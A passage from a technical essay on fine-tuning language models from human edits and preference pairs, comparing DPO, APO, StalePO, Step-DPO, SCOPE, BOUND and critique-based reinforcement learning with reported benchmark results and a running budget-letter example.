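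If the warning is still very rare after fine-tuning, it is too early to start DPO. The revisions may not contain the warning often enough, or the training may have been too short or its learning rate too low. If fine-tuning made the warning more common but it becomes rarer during DPO, then DPO is undoing the effect of fine-tuning. Shorter letters that no longer mention a total suggest that the policy is learning to avoid the fault by saying less.

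With the summed loss, the developer should track the log-probabilities of the warning and of the draft separately. If the margin grows while the warning stays as unlikely as before, $\lambda$ is too small. If the edited letter and the draft both become more likely and the gap between them hardly changes, $\lambda$ is probably too large, and the model is learning little from the rejected letters. Repetition can appear with either recipe. In the image experiments, removing the anchor term from the smaller model's loss raised the share of endlessly repeating responses from 0.6% to 6.7% but the hallucination rate only from 11.6% to 13.2%, so a developer who tracked only hallucinations could easily have missed the repetition.

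## Choosing a loss when the edit is worse than the model's own answer

Fine-tuning on an edit makes sense only if the edit is worth imitating. It usually is when an editor has just corrected the current model's draft, but edits go out of date. Suppose last year's model wrote a stiff, repetitive letter, and an editor added the warning about the wrong total. This year's model writes a much better letter but still leaves out the warning. The edited letter is better than the original draft, but worse than the new model's letter in everything except the warning.

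Training the new model to reproduce the edit would teach it the stiff prose along with the warning. The developer could pay for new edits after every upgrade, or try to train the model only on what the editor changed.

Dhaipule and colleagues call such preference data stale. They compare the edit with the current policy's own response on each quality separately, such as accuracy or style. The data are stale if the edit is better on a few qualities and worse on the rest in a substantial share of examples. Amazon's old translation edits probably fit this definition because the editors stayed close to the older system's wording.

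### Losses that set a direction

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give an example of how DPO can make a policy worse. The chosen response deserves 8 out of 10, the rejected one 6, and the policy's usual response 9. DPO can widen the gap in likelihood between the chosen and rejected responses by making the chosen one more likely, which can move the policy away from its better usual response.

Their alternative, anchored preference optimization (APO), specifies which way each probability should move. Let $r_w = \beta \log \rho_\theta(y_w)$ and $r_l = \beta \log \rho_\theta(y_l)$ be the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. Both are zero at the start of training, and a positive score means that the response has become more likely. The two main losses are

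$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l).$$

APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. APO-down lowers both, but lowers the rejected one more. APO-zero is the better choice when the chosen responses are better than what the policy writes, and APO-down is the better choice when they are worse.

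*Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) points out that APO-zero acts on the two scores separately. Suppose the rejected response has lost 60 nats, the chosen one hasn't changed, and $\beta$ is 0.1. DPO's margin is then 6 and the pair's weight has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.002, so DPO has almost stopped raising the chosen response's probability. APO-zero still raises it at full strength, because its weight on the chosen response depends only on $r_w$, which is still zero. That weight becomes small when $r_w$ is far from zero in either direction, so APO-zero can also stall on a long rewrite that has gained 40 nats but is still improbable.

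APO-down works less directly than its name suggests. At the first step, its two terms push the chosen response in opposite directions and cancel out, so only the rejected response gets a direct push. As the rejected response becomes less likely, the downward push on the chosen one starts to outweigh the upward push. For any given $r_l$ below zero, the loss is lowest when $r_w$ is half of $r_l$. These are only the direct effects. Because the responses share parameters, an update can still move a probability the other way.

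### Evidence from weaker winners

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested the rule on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in their 2024 CLAIR experiments. In the off-policy dataset, about 80% of the chosen answers came from models that ranked below Llama on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The table shows the change on the two versions of MixEval-Hard, in percentage points, averaged over all checkpoints.

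| Chosen answers | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly from weaker models | −0.74 / +2.85 | −1.99 / +1.26 | +0.64 / +3.52 |
| Better of two Llama answers | +0.56 / +2.71 | +0.02 / +2.19 | +1.60 / +3.06 |
| GPT-4-turbo's revisions | −1.68 / +2.77 | +2.93 / +4.39 | −5.22 / −3.61 |

The rule holds clearly for the revisions, where choosing the wrong loss made the result about 8 points worse. With weaker winners, APO-down did best on both versions, but its lead over DPO was only 0.7 to 1.4 points. On AlpacaEval, DPO gained slightly more, 2.94 points compared with 2.40 for APO-down.

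The middle row doesn't fit the rule. The better of two Llama answers should be slightly better than Llama's average answer, so by the rule APO-zero should do better, but APO-down had the higher averages. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend APO-zero here because its best checkpoint scored higher, but they picked that checkpoint by its score on the test itself. It is safer to conclude that APO-down does serious harm when the chosen responses are much better than the policy's own, and that the choice of loss matters less when they are close in quality.

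A batch of old edits may contain both kinds of pair. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest using a reward model to choose the loss for each pair, but they didn't test this. For the budget letter, the reward model would have to score the warning highly enough, or it would rate the new model's fluent letter above the edit.

### The three parts of StalePO

Dhaipule and colleagues wanted to use the old edits to improve a version of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, with 120 billion parameters. Each training example has four texts: the English source with a style guide and required terms, the old system's draft, the human edit, and a translation $y_b$ sampled from GPT-OSS before training. Their loss, StalePO, is

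$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{StalePO}} = \sigma(\tilde r_w) - \sigma(\tilde r_w - \tilde r_l) + \lambda \max\!\left(0,\; \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_b \mid x)}\right).$$

The first two terms are APO-down with modified scores. They penalize the policy for making an inferior edit more likely, while still training it to prefer the edit to the draft.

The last term is an anchor that adds a penalty whenever the policy gives $y_b$ a lower probability than the reference model does, and is zero otherwise. Without it, nothing in APO-down prevents the policy's own good translations from becoming less likely when the edit and the draft both do.

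The third part is inside the modified scores:

$$\tilde r(y) = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \alpha \sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right).$$

The sum measures how far the policy's next-token probabilities have moved from the reference model's at each position in $y$. In an ordinary log-ratio, a rise at one word can cancel a fall at another, so a response's total probability can stay the same while the policy concentrates on a few tokens at each step. KL divergences are never negative, so they can't cancel. Because training pushes the scores down, adding the sum discourages large changes at individual positions, which is meant to keep the model's translations varied.

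### Results on Hindi and Turkish

For Hindi, the researchers used the roughly 24,000 edits they had selected for style and punctuation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked 5,000 test segments for seven qualities: legality, markup, terminology, local formats, style, accuracy and fluency. Professional translators checked 2,000 segments in the same way. The table gives changes from the untrained model in percentage points. The last column is the share of segments that passed all seven checks.

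| Training | Style | Fluency | Accuracy | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the edits | +2.0 | +12.1 | +1.5 | +1.8 |
| DPO | +1.0 | +0.7 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| APO-down alone | +2.3 | +0.2 | −1.2 | +0.6 |
| DPO with the anchor | +1.2 | +0.9 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| DPO with the token-level term | +1.4 | +1.8 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| APO-down with the anchor | +15.4 | +16.9 | −6.4 | +7.4 |
| StalePO | +20.9 | +16.5 | −5.4 | +14.9 |
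| StalePO, human checks | +15.9 | +37.3 | −3.5 | +13.8 |

The human result is the strongest evidence that the gain is real, although the improvement in fluency that the translators found was more than twice as large as the one the automatic judge found. Amazon doesn't allow the researchers to publish the underlying pass rates, so we can't tell how many segments still fail.

The fall in accuracy is a real drawback. Dhaipule and colleagues say the model simplified translations that didn't need it. The translators traced most of the loss to minor cases of untranslated text, while mistranslations and omissions hardly changed. The style guide asks for some everyday English words in Hindi script, so the model may have learned this rule and applied it too widely.

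For the word "enter", the human edit uses a formal Hindi word, while StalePO's translation uses the English word in Hindi script, as the style guide requires. Here the model went further than the editor in the direction it had learned from the editor's other changes. Across the test set, StalePO's translations were also less similar to the human edits than the untrained model's were. BLEU, which measures shared word sequences, fell from 37.4 to 36.4, while SFT raised it to 45.8. A developer who judged the methods by similarity to the old edits would therefore have chosen SFT, even though StalePO was the better method.

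SFT slightly raised the share of translations that passed every check, although it lowered the pass rate for terminology by 3.3 points and for legality by 1.7. Imitating old edits was a poor use of them here, but it did less harm than the theory might suggest.

The Turkish gain was smaller, at 4.6 points, while DPO lowered the score by 0.2. Style improved by 2.3 points, fluency by 1.3 and accuracy by 1.0. The 10,000 Turkish edits were not selected for style, and the untrained model already made fewer style errors in Turkish. Either difference could explain the smaller gain. No human translators checked the Turkish results.

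### Which parts StalePO needs

No part of StalePO did much by itself. According to the paper, stale edits improve the model only when all three parts are combined, but APO-down with the anchor already achieved half of StalePO's improvement. The anchor seems essential, since the other two parts together left the model about where it started without it. A modest anchor strength of $\lambda = 0.5$ brought a large improvement, and higher values added little.

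The training curves suggest why. With APO-down alone, the policy moved steadily away from its own translations. Both anchored versions brought the anchor penalty under control within about 70 steps and ended with a penalty roughly a hundred times smaller than in the unanchored runs. The token-level term worked best at a low setting, $\alpha = 0.25$.

The experiments don't test the anchor and the token-level term together without the downward push, so they don't show that the push is necessary alongside them. Each method had only one training run, and all used the same learning rate. The researchers adjusted $\beta$ and the other coefficients for each method, but DPO might have done more at a higher learning rate.

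### Weak pairs that improve a stronger model

Geng and colleagues argue that models can learn from weak pairs even with ordinary DPO. Their delta learning hypothesis is that preference training on some natural pairs improves the model beyond the quality of the chosen response, even though SFT on that response doesn't help because it is no better than what the model already writes. The delta is the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected responses.

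Their first test used UltraFeedback without answers from models rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena. In a second test, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of the 3-billion-parameter model, so no chosen answer was better than what the 8B model could already write. The table gives average benchmark scores, including a later result from *Olmo 3*.

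| Model trained | Chosen responses | Before | SFT on chosen | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Weaker models | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Weaker models | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Its own | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B, development version | Qwen3-32B | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |

As a control in the second test, Geng and colleagues reversed the labels so that the smaller model's answers counted as better, and the score fell to 63.2. The gain therefore depended on which model's answers were labeled better, though it was only 0.4 points.

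Their larger gain, from training Tülu-3-8B-SFT on answers from two small Qwen models, is less clear evidence for the hypothesis because the model that wrote the chosen answers was about as good as Tülu on average (57.5) and far better on the MATH benchmark (63.1 compared with 31.2). A stricter test paired chosen answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with rejected answers from a 0.5-billion-parameter one. Tülu's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 76.0 to 79.8 after training on these pairs, although the model that wrote the chosen answers scored only 66.2.

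*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a model that reasons step by step. DPO on pairs from two weak models worked about as well as DPO on correct and incorrect solutions by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, while SFT on the weak chosen solutions made the model worse. The explanation is less clear, though, because training on any of the four combinations of correct and incorrect solutions raised the mathematics score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when the pairs marked an incorrect solution as better than a correct one. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. Some of the gain may also come from DPO having a general effect on this model, whatever the pairs contrast.

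### Why the difference can point the right way

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier that a single vector describes. A model's accuracy depends on the angle between its vector and the true one. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of that angle for the model in training, the better teacher and the worse teacher. The main condition for improvement is

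$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, N,$$

where $N$ measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's own errors. The left side depends on the gap between the teachers, so both can be worse than the student. It shrinks as the student approaches perfection. In high dimensions, random errors rarely line up, which keeps $N$ small.

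The errors of real language models aren't random. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* shows that when one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, a harmless feature such as a bulleted list can reveal which response was chosen. If the feature appears in a share $p_c$ of chosen responses and $p_r$ of rejected ones, and the two models write independently, the best guess from that feature alone is right with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12|p_c - p_r|$. More data from the same two models doesn't weaken this shortcut.

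In the paper, training OLMo2-1B-SFT on several such datasets lowered its average score by 0.14 points, while training on answers from many models, ranked by an AI judge, raised it by 4.80. In the Qwen and Gemma pairs, the chosen answer was longer more than 80% of the time. The OLMo pairs had no such length bias, and training on them still gave poor results, but in one of them a classifier could often identify the chosen answer from its formatting.

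Old edits carry a similar risk, because one system wrote all the drafts and a small group of editors may have written all the corrections. But they have an advantage over answers from two separate models, because any fault the editor left alone appears in both the draft and the edit, so it largely cancels when training contrasts them. Errors that editors repeatedly introduce are the most likely to do harm.

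### What Olmo 3 adds

*Olmo 3* used 200,000 preference pairs to train its reasoning models. Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. The report suggests that SFT on the chosen responses lowered the score because they were weaker than the data the model had already learned from. But Qwen3-32B averaged 83.2 on the same tests, while the model being trained averaged 70.3. The result shows that DPO can use responses that SFT can't, but it doesn't show that weak responses can improve a stronger model.

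The gain wasn't uniform either. The score on a 2025 mathematics competition rose from 58.8 to 66.3, while the score for following precise instructions fell from 79.7 to 75.2. In a separate comparison, the final average was 74.1 with DPO before reinforcement learning and 71.9 without it, although each figure comes from a single run.

For the models that answer without extended reasoning, the team combined delta learning with AI-judged pairs. Geng and Lambert (2026) explain in *Research in the Wild* that they made sure the pool included answers from weak models and used the worst response as the rejected one. They also list side effects, including length bias and models that introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen.

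### Does the difference matter more than the winner?

These experiments support learning from the difference, but the quality of the chosen response can still matter. In their DPO experiments, Pan and colleagues found that it mattered most. Part of that effect could come from the quality gap between the two responses, because improving the chosen response while keeping the same rejected one widens the gap. But better chosen responses still gave better results when they held the gap constant.

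Their formula for the ideal DPO policy, which amplifies differences between chosen and rejected responses, helps reconcile the two findings. Suppose 30% of chosen solutions include a check of the result, compared with 20% of rejected ones and 50% of the policy's own. SFT would lower the policy's rate towards 30%. If checking is independent of everything else in the solution, the DPO formula gives a rate of 63% at a $\beta$ of 1 and over 99% at a $\beta$ of 0.1. DPO can therefore reinforce a behavior that is already more common in the policy's responses than in the chosen ones.

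By the same formula, if $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the ideal policy is exactly the distribution of chosen responses, so their quality limits the policy's. A weak chosen response can also have faults that the rejected one lacks, and DPO will teach the model those faults. Geng and colleagues found smaller gains when the chosen responses were much worse than the policy's.

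### Old edits that contain a rare behaviour

StalePO probably wouldn't teach the model to warn about the wrong total. Its first step mainly makes the old draft less likely, and almost none of the probability the draft loses would go to a warning that appears once in 10,000 letters. Later steps also make the edited letter less likely, including its warning.

The anchor also makes the warning harder to learn, because the new model's own letter lacks it. If the policy included the warning in 90% of letters, the probability of the model's own letter would fall to about a tenth of its former value, a drop of 2.3 nats. At $\lambda = 1$, the penalty would be 2.3, while the preference terms can improve by at most 1. The policy could avoid the penalty by making the rest of the letter more predictable, but nothing in the loss would direct it towards the warning.

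StalePO better suits a quality that the current model sometimes shows, such as conversational wording. For a rare behaviour, the developer should take the warning from the old edit and add it to a letter written by the current model. This new edit is better than the model's own answer, so SFT and APO-zero are suitable again.

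## Keeping corrections close to what the model writes

Moving the warning from an old edit into the current model's letter keeps the editor's addition without the unfamiliar prose around it. Other methods get a similar result by changing only the faulty part of a response, or by having the model write the correction itself.

### Correcting the learner's own mistakes

The idea comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task such as driving by copying an expert's recorded actions. The recordings cover only the situations the expert gets into. A learner that drifts towards the edge of the road has no example of how to steer back, so its first mistake tends to cause more. If it has a 1% chance of going wrong at each of 100 steps and never recovers, it will spend an average of about 37 steps off course, compared with one if it recovers straight away.

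*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner trains on the expert's recordings and then attempts the task. The expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reached. The developer adds these examples to the dataset, retrains the learner on all of it and repeats the process. *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) describes this as the expert teaching the learner how to recover from past mistakes. In the original experiments, which included steering in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros., DAgger did better than earlier methods.

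Errors also cascade when a model predicts a long sequence one step at a time, and *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that collecting data in this way can reduce them. A language model has this problem because each token depends on the tokens it has already written. If it trains only on an expert's full responses, it learns to continue the expert's text, but in use it has to continue its own. Training on an edit of the model's draft partly solves this, because the text before the first change is the model's own and the model learns what to do from a position it actually reaches. Once a long rewrite begins, the model is again training to continue someone else's text.

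### Keeping the text before the first mistake

If a response consists of steps, the developer can keep everything before the first mistake and correct only what follows. Lai and colleagues introduced a preference method of this kind, Step-DPO, for mathematics problems in 2024. As *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) explains, each pair contains a problem $x$, the correct opening steps $s_{<k}$, and two versions of the next step: a correct one, $s_k^w$, and an incorrect one, $s_k^l$. The loss is the DPO loss with the opening steps treated as part of the prompt:

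$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho_\theta(s_k^w \mid x, s_{<k}) - \log \rho_\theta(s_k^l \mid x, s_{<k})]\big)\Big].$$

As before, $\rho_\theta$ is the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. The loss leaves out the later steps of the failed solution, so training doesn't discourage steps that followed sensibly from a wrong number. Step-DPO still requires finding the first mistake, and according to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), it relies on the judgment of stronger models to build its pairs.

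The budget letter suits this approach if the policy reasons before it writes. Suppose it lists the budget lines, notes that the total is 42,800 and starts drafting. The first wrong step is copying the total without checking it. The correction keeps the list, adds up the lines to get 48,200 and continues from there. Once both totals are in its context, the policy is much more likely to give a warning, so the rest of the correction may already be close to what it would write.

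Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Recycling Failures*, compared correcting part of a solution with replacing all of it. Their method, SCOPE, builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several attempts at each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. An attempt with a wrong answer scores zero even if only its last step is wrong.

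When at least two attempts at a problem fail, SCOPE repairs one of them. A process reward model estimates whether each step of a solution is correct and finds the first step that scores below a threshold. SCOPE favours attempts of ordinary length in which most of the text passes this check. DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, then continues from the last good step, and the repaired solution replaces the failed attempt. If only one attempt fails, SCOPE does not repair it, because the repair would give every attempt the same score and leave nothing to compare.

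The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 19.1% |
| The policy's own attempts | 39.2% |
| Whole attempts replaced | 43.4% |
| Repaired from the first wrong step by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 44.6% |
| Repaired from the first wrong step by DeepSeek-R1 | 46.6% |

On every test, the scores for whole replacement match those of LUFFY, an earlier method that trains on complete expert solutions. The comparison is therefore less controlled than it looks, because it seems to use a different method rather than SCOPE with one part changed.

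Ren and colleagues conclude from the Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct result that staying close to the policy matters more than the teacher's ability. But the weaker teacher did only 1.2 points better than whole replacement, and switching to DeepSeek-R1 added another 2.0 points, so the teacher's ability seems to matter at least as much as closeness to the policy.

The results for a weaker policy are more relevant to rare behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 3.7% before training, 3.5% after training on its own attempts, and 10.5% after training with SCOPE, whose repaired solutions contained successes that the model could learn from.

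SCOPE also limits how strongly the policy trains on unfamiliar text. It multiplies the training signal for each token of the repair by $p/(p+1)$, where $p$ is the token's current probability under the policy. A token with a probability of 90% gets a weight of 0.47, while one at 1 in 10,000 gets about 0.0001. This may help keep training stable, but the policy would learn almost nothing from the first token of the budget warning.

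### Preference pairs for a search agent

SCOPE uses reinforcement learning, while *BOUND* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to preference pairs. Its policy is a 4-billion-parameter model that answers questions by searching for documents several times in a row. Such an agent can drift from the question. While looking for facts about Einstein, for example, it might read about another physicist, Lenard, and start searching for him instead. Each later search can look reasonable given the one before it.

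A stronger teacher model reviews each step of the agent's own searches. It first writes a brief that restates the question and its constraints and lists what is still missing, which helps it keep to the question when the agent strays. If the search ended in a wrong answer, the teacher corrects the steps it considers mistaken. Each correction becomes the chosen response, and the agent's original step becomes the rejected one. If the search succeeded, the agent's supported answer becomes the chosen response, and an unnecessary further search becomes the rejected one. Both responses in a pair follow the same search history.

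Niu and colleagues ran DPO on 2,424 of these pairs. They also trained the same starting model with SFT on complete searches by the teacher and tested versions of BOUND with different corrections. The table shows accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions, and the share of exact answers on Bamboogle, an easier set.

| Training | BrowseComp-Plus | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9% | 28.8% |
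| SFT on the teacher's complete searches | 24.8% | 36.8% |
| BOUND, corrections by the agent | 21.7% | 36.8% |
| BOUND, corrections that ignore the agent's step | 24.6% | 38.4% |
| BOUND | 29.6% | 42.4% |

The full method clearly beat SFT on complete searches, though the two differ in their data and their loss. When the teacher wrote its corrections without seeing the agent's step or the error in it, BOUND did no better than SFT on BrowseComp-Plus. The corrections therefore had to address the mistakes the agent made at the positions it reached, because correcting it at those positions was not enough by itself.

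These are good results for DPO on responses that another model wrote. Each correction is only one step long, which probably helps, because a short correction can't contain much unfamiliar wording.

### Are self-written corrections better?

Lai and colleagues claimed in their 2024 paper on Step-DPO that corrections a model generates itself work better than corrections from humans or GPT-4, because outside text is too far from the model's own distribution. In BOUND, however, replacing the teacher's corrections with the agent's own lowered accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus from 29.6% to 21.7%. The agent still did better than before training, but some of that gain may come from the pairs about when to stop searching, which this change didn't affect.

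Both findings could be right. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can discard most self-written corrections that reach the wrong result, so the remaining ones are usually correct as well as close to what the model already writes. The next query in a search is much harder to check, and an agent whose queries have drifted from the question may write a correction that drifts too. A program can check whether a correction to the budget letter mentions both totals, so that case is closer to the mathematics one.

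*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) introduces a later method, SFS-DPO, which doesn't settle the question because it takes its correct steps from the Step-DPO dataset. After a round of Step-DPO, which trains the model to avoid mistakes, a second stage keeps the wrong step and puts the correction after it. This trains the model to recover from mistakes, as DAgger does. The chosen continuation identifies the mistake and gives the right step, while the rejected continuation carries on from the mistake.

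The study trained seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Averaged over the seven models and four tests, accuracy was 56.8% before training, 58.2% after Step-DPO and 59.2% after SFS-DPO. A version in which GPT-4o also explained each mistake reached 59.5%. The second stage adds four passes of training, so the extra training could account for some of the one-point gain over Step-DPO. All seven models used the same data, so most of the mistakes they learned to correct were probably not their own.

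The second stage doesn't work well alone. One Qwen2-7B model started at 53.9% on the MATH test and scored 53.1% without the round of Step-DPO, but 55.6% with it. Telling a model to flag its errors seems to help little if it can't produce the right step afterwards.

Recovery is also a natural way to teach the budget warning. The whole letter can stay exactly as the policy wrote it, with the correction added as a note at the end: "Before you send this, check the total. The lines add up to 48,200, not 42,800." But a trained model may still miss many errors. After SFS-DPO, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct flagged only 33.2% of its wrong steps. Two earlier SFT-based methods flagged 49.9% and 54.6% but gave fewer correct answers, so more warnings don't necessarily mean better responses.

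### Revising after a critique

Anthropic's Constitutional AI had a model critique and revise its own drafts before fine-tuning. Newer methods do this during reinforcement learning, so the revisions always come from the current policy. In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) began with problems that ordinary sampling had failed to solve. After reinforcement learning, their version of Qwen2.5-7B still got about 29% of its training questions wrong in all four attempts.

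They then asked the model to revise these failed solutions. When told only that a solution was wrong, it solved 7.1% of the questions. Also giving it the correct final answer didn't help (6.9%), but with a step-by-step critique from another model, it solved 55.4%. The 7.1% roughly measures how often simply trying again works, so the critique helped a lot. Some of that gain may come from information the critic supplied, since a detailed critique can include the calculation that the first model got wrong.

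The training method Critique-GRPO draws several attempts at each problem. If none is correct, the policy receives a critique of each attempt and revises it. The method keeps a few revisions, choosing correct ones where possible, and adds them to the original attempts. It then trains the policy on the combined group as answers to the original question, without the critique. In correct revisions, it gives extra weight to tokens to which the policy assigns low probability.

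The table shows average accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B on eight reasoning tests.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
| SFT on correct revisions | 35.2% |
| GRPO | 41.2% |
| GRPO without the KL penalty | 42.7% |
| GRPO, then SFT on revisions of the remaining failures | 43.2% |
| Critique-GRPO | 47.1% |

The extra weight on unlikely tokens contributed more to the gain over GRPO than the revisions did. With the KL penalty removed, adding one random revision per problem raised the average by 0.6 points, preferring correct revisions added another 0.7, and the extra weight added 3.1. About 70% of the 3.1-point gain came from a single competition test, where accuracy rose from 45.0% to 62.5%, so the true benefit of the weighting may be smaller.

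The outside critic may not be essential. When Qwen3-8B wrote its own critiques, it averaged 68.1%, compared with 68.3% with an outside critic and 63.8% with GRPO. The self-critiquing version also beat GRPO on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, at every number of attempts from 1 to 256. A model that had only become more consistent on problems it could already solve would normally lose its lead as the number of attempts grew.

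### Learning to manage without the feedback

A policy can get good at using feedback without improving its first answer. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers a prompt $x_0$, a much larger model criticises the answer, and the policy then writes a second answer, $y_1$. Users will see only first answers, so training has to use the good second answers to improve the first ones.

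Their self-distillation method does this by training the policy on $y_1$ as a response to $x_0$ alone. The update follows

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R(x_0, y_1) - b_0)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x_0)\big],$$

where $R$ is the reward and $b_0$ is the average reward of the policy's first answers to that prompt. Subtracting the average reward of the second answers would be more usual, but it causes a problem. If feedback makes every second answer correct, they all equal their own average and the update is zero. Compared with first answers that are right 10% of the time, each correct second answer still has an advantage of 0.9.

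Song and colleagues also leave out a standard correction for sampling $y_1$ from a different prompt. That correction multiplies each update by $\pi(y_1 \mid x_0)/\pi(y_1 \mid x_1)$, where $x_1$ is the prompt with the first answer and feedback added. They found that it made training unstable. It would also remove the benefit of sampling with feedback when the behaviour is rare. If a letter with the warning is 10,000 times less likely without the feedback, the correction shrinks its update by the same factor, and the policy learns from such letters only at the rate it would have sampled them without feedback.

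A second method, feedback modelling, adds a task in which the policy predicts the critique of its answer. For the budget letter, the policy would practise writing that the total doesn't match the lines. The table compares both methods with GRPO on the accuracy of the first answer.

| Test | Before | GRPO, first answers only | GRPO, both answers | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
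| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |

The first three tests are logic puzzles. Binary Matrix comes closest to a rare behaviour, because the policy solved it only about once in 1,000 attempts. GRPO on first answers barely improved accuracy on this puzzle, while training with feedback raised it above 95%. Ordinary GRPO on both answers did almost as well on Binary Matrix, but on the other tests it generally gave no clear improvement over training on first answers. Gains on MATH500 were much smaller, perhaps because its problems differ more from the training set.

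Self-distillation did better than imitating the correct second answers, which is close to SFT on screened revisions. It worked less well when the feedback showed only whether the policy's answer was correct.

In *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an agent's policy rewrites an action in response to a critique, then trains to produce the rewritten action without the critique. One round of rewriting was enough in practice.

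Critique-GRPO and the methods of Song and colleagues use online reinforcement learning rather than training on preference pairs. The policy generates new revisions throughout training, and a reward function scores them. Their success shows that a policy can learn to produce on its first attempt what it could previously write only after feedback, even when it started with almost no successes. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, SFT on a fixed set of revisions captured only a small part of that benefit. The online results don't show that DPO would learn the same behaviour from a stored set of drafts and revisions.

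### Collecting new corrections after each round

A developer who relies on stored pairs can get some of the advantage of online training by collecting new pairs after each round. The policy writes new drafts, editors or a reviser correct them, and training continues. After the first round on the budget letters, the policy may warn about wrong totals but miss a duplicated line, or warn about correct budgets. The first batch of edits can't correct these faults if the original drafts never contained them.

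The editing work also shrinks as the policy improves. If the policy includes the warning in 30% of letters, 7,000 of 10,000 new drafts need an edit. At 90%, only 1,000 do. Similarly, SCOPE could keep a steadily larger share of each failed solution as training progressed.

Kim and colleagues calculate how much repeated sampling can save in a simplified model of DPO. Let $C$ measure how poorly the starting policy covers the responses that matter, $\epsilon$ the acceptable error, and $R$ the largest distance allowed between the starting policy's parameters and the ideal ones. Ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors, a learner that samples only from the starting policy needs about $C/\epsilon^2$ comparisons in the worst case. One that samples again from the updated policy in each round needs about

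$$\max\left(C \ln\frac{R}{\epsilon},\; \frac{R^2}{\epsilon^2}\right).$$

With $C$ at 9,000, $R$ at 10 and $\epsilon$ at 0.1, that is about 41,000 comparisons instead of 900,000.

$C$ appears in both formulas, so repeating the process doesn't remove the difficulty of finding the behaviour in the first place. For the starting policy, $C$ is at most the largest factor by which the ideal policy makes any response more likely, and it may be much smaller. Raising the probability of the budget warning from 1 in 10,000 to 90% is a factor of 9,000, so $C$ is at most 9,000 here. If SFT on edits first raises that probability to 30%, the limit falls to 3, and new samples become useful immediately.

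Kim and colleagues also prove that two rounds are enough, without the dependence on $C$, if half of each batch comes from a fixed distribution designed to cover the whole range of responses. This supports adding supplied text to the policy's own samples, although a batch of edits covers a much narrower range than their proof assumes. They didn't test this version experimentally.

Ordinary repeated DPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 32.0% to 39.8%, then 43.2% and 45.4%, over three rounds. Three passes over fixed data reached 41.3%. On a summarisation task, DPO on the first round's data stopped improving after one pass, while repeated sampling continued to help. Both tasks measure general quality, so the results show that fresh samples help, but not that repetition can uncover a rare behaviour.

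### What a closer correction can leave out

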